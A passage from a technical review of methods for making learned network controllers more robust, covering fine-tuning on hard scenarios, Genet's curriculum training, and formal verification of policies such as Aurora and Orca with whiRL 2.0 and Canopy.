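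These results are partly due to the fine-tuning data. The largest set combined scenarios from all five search methods but contained no normal traffic, so fine-tuning did nothing to maintain the policies' performance in normal traffic. At the invented four-way junction, by contrast, the signal policy trained on three demand patterns did nearly as well on the original pattern as a policy trained on that pattern alone.

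Sage was at a further disadvantage because Hè and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings of its own behaviour in the difficult scenarios, while the rule learner had labels showing what BBR or another reference did better. A fairer test would give both methods the same information.

When retraining works, it can correct a general fault, such as Park's tendency to choose slow servers, without a separate rule for each situation. It also adds nothing to the decision time.

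Curriculum training is meant to secure these advantages by selecting the conditions the policy trains on. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains that simply widening the range of conditions can make a policy worse, because each training update uses only about 20 to 50 random environments. If these differ greatly between updates, the updates can push the policy in different directions.

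Xia and colleagues' method, Genet, looks for environments where the policy falls furthest behind a rule-based algorithm and adds them to the training. They reason that if the algorithm can do better in an environment, the policy can probably learn to do better there too. Compared with ordinary training, Genet improved performance by 8–25% for video streaming, 14–24% for congestion control and 15% for load balancing. The researchers tested it in both simulations and the real world, so their evidence is closer to actual use than REGUARD's.

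Genet shares the main idea of regret search but uses a single reference algorithm, so it misses environments where that algorithm also does badly but another would do well. Xia and colleagues do not promise good results outside the training ranges or against deliberately chosen worst cases. In Hè and colleagues' tests, 20 rounds of Genet protected the policies less well than the rules did. But Genet is designed to improve average performance, so an operator who cares mainly about the average might still prefer it.

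### Proving properties of the policy

Search can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out violations of properties that engineers can state precisely, such as "if delays stay long, the sender eventually slows down".

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) proves that Aurora, a learned congestion controller, eventually slows down if network conditions stay poor. Aurora's input is 30 numbers, three measurements from each of the last ten decisions, and its neural network has 48 hidden neurons. The paper's tool, whiRL 2.0, uses k-induction. It looks for any k decisions in a row, from any starting point, in which network conditions are poor and Aurora never slows down. If no such sequence exists, no run of any length can contain one.

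The proof succeeded with k = 5 after about 4.5 hours, so under the stated conditions Aurora slows down at least once in every five decisions. A matching proof that Aurora eventually speeds up when conditions are excellent needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The tool's earlier version could find violations within a limited number of steps but couldn't prove such properties for long runs.

Hè and colleagues consider verification impractical for Sage because it would require a formal model of the policy, queues, losses and delays, and of how they interact. This objection is fair when the goal is to establish how far Sage can fall behind BBR. It is weaker for simple properties like those checked for Aurora, because Amir and colleagues did not need to predict the network exactly and instead let it return any readings within a stated range. But such a property is much weaker than good performance,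 since a sender that slows down by a tiny amount every fifth decision satisfies it.

Proofs also take much longer as k increases, because the tool has to analyse k linked copies of the network and its running time can grow exponentially. Sage's input has 69 numbers, more than twice as many as Aurora's.

Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora that earned similar rewards, and found that they failed on different kinds of unfamiliar input. Correction rules learned for one policy may therefore not fit a retrained copy with the same average reward, so an operator would have to repeat the search after each retraining.

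Verification can also guide training. In *C3*, later renamed Canopy, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) start from Orca, a learned controller that multiplies the congestion window chosen by Cubic by a factor between a quarter and four. They found that random errors of at most 5% in the measured delay could make Orca leave much of the link unused.

During training, their verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the policy could produce from them. Suppose the permitted outputs run from −1 to 0 and the calculated range runs from −0.3 to 0.2. The range exceeds the upper limit by 0.2, and the policy loses reward accordingly. The size of the excess helps show which changes improve the policy, which a simple pass-or-fail result would not.

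The 95th-percentile queueing delay was up to 78% lower than with Orca, at similar link utilization. Yang and colleagues obtained proofs for large parts of the input range but not all of it. Each proof covers a single decision, so it doesn't bound performance over a whole run. Unlike REGUARD, their method requires access to the neural network's weights and retraining, but it covers every input in the proven range, including those no search would have tried.

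A proof also depends on whether the engineers wrote the property down correctly. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) traces an error in whiRL's results for Aurora to a wrongly encoded property, and reports that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. Engineers can check a proof with little effort by running a scenario search. If the policy shows the forbidden behaviour in conditions that the proof supposedly covers, either the property or the model behind the proof is wrong.
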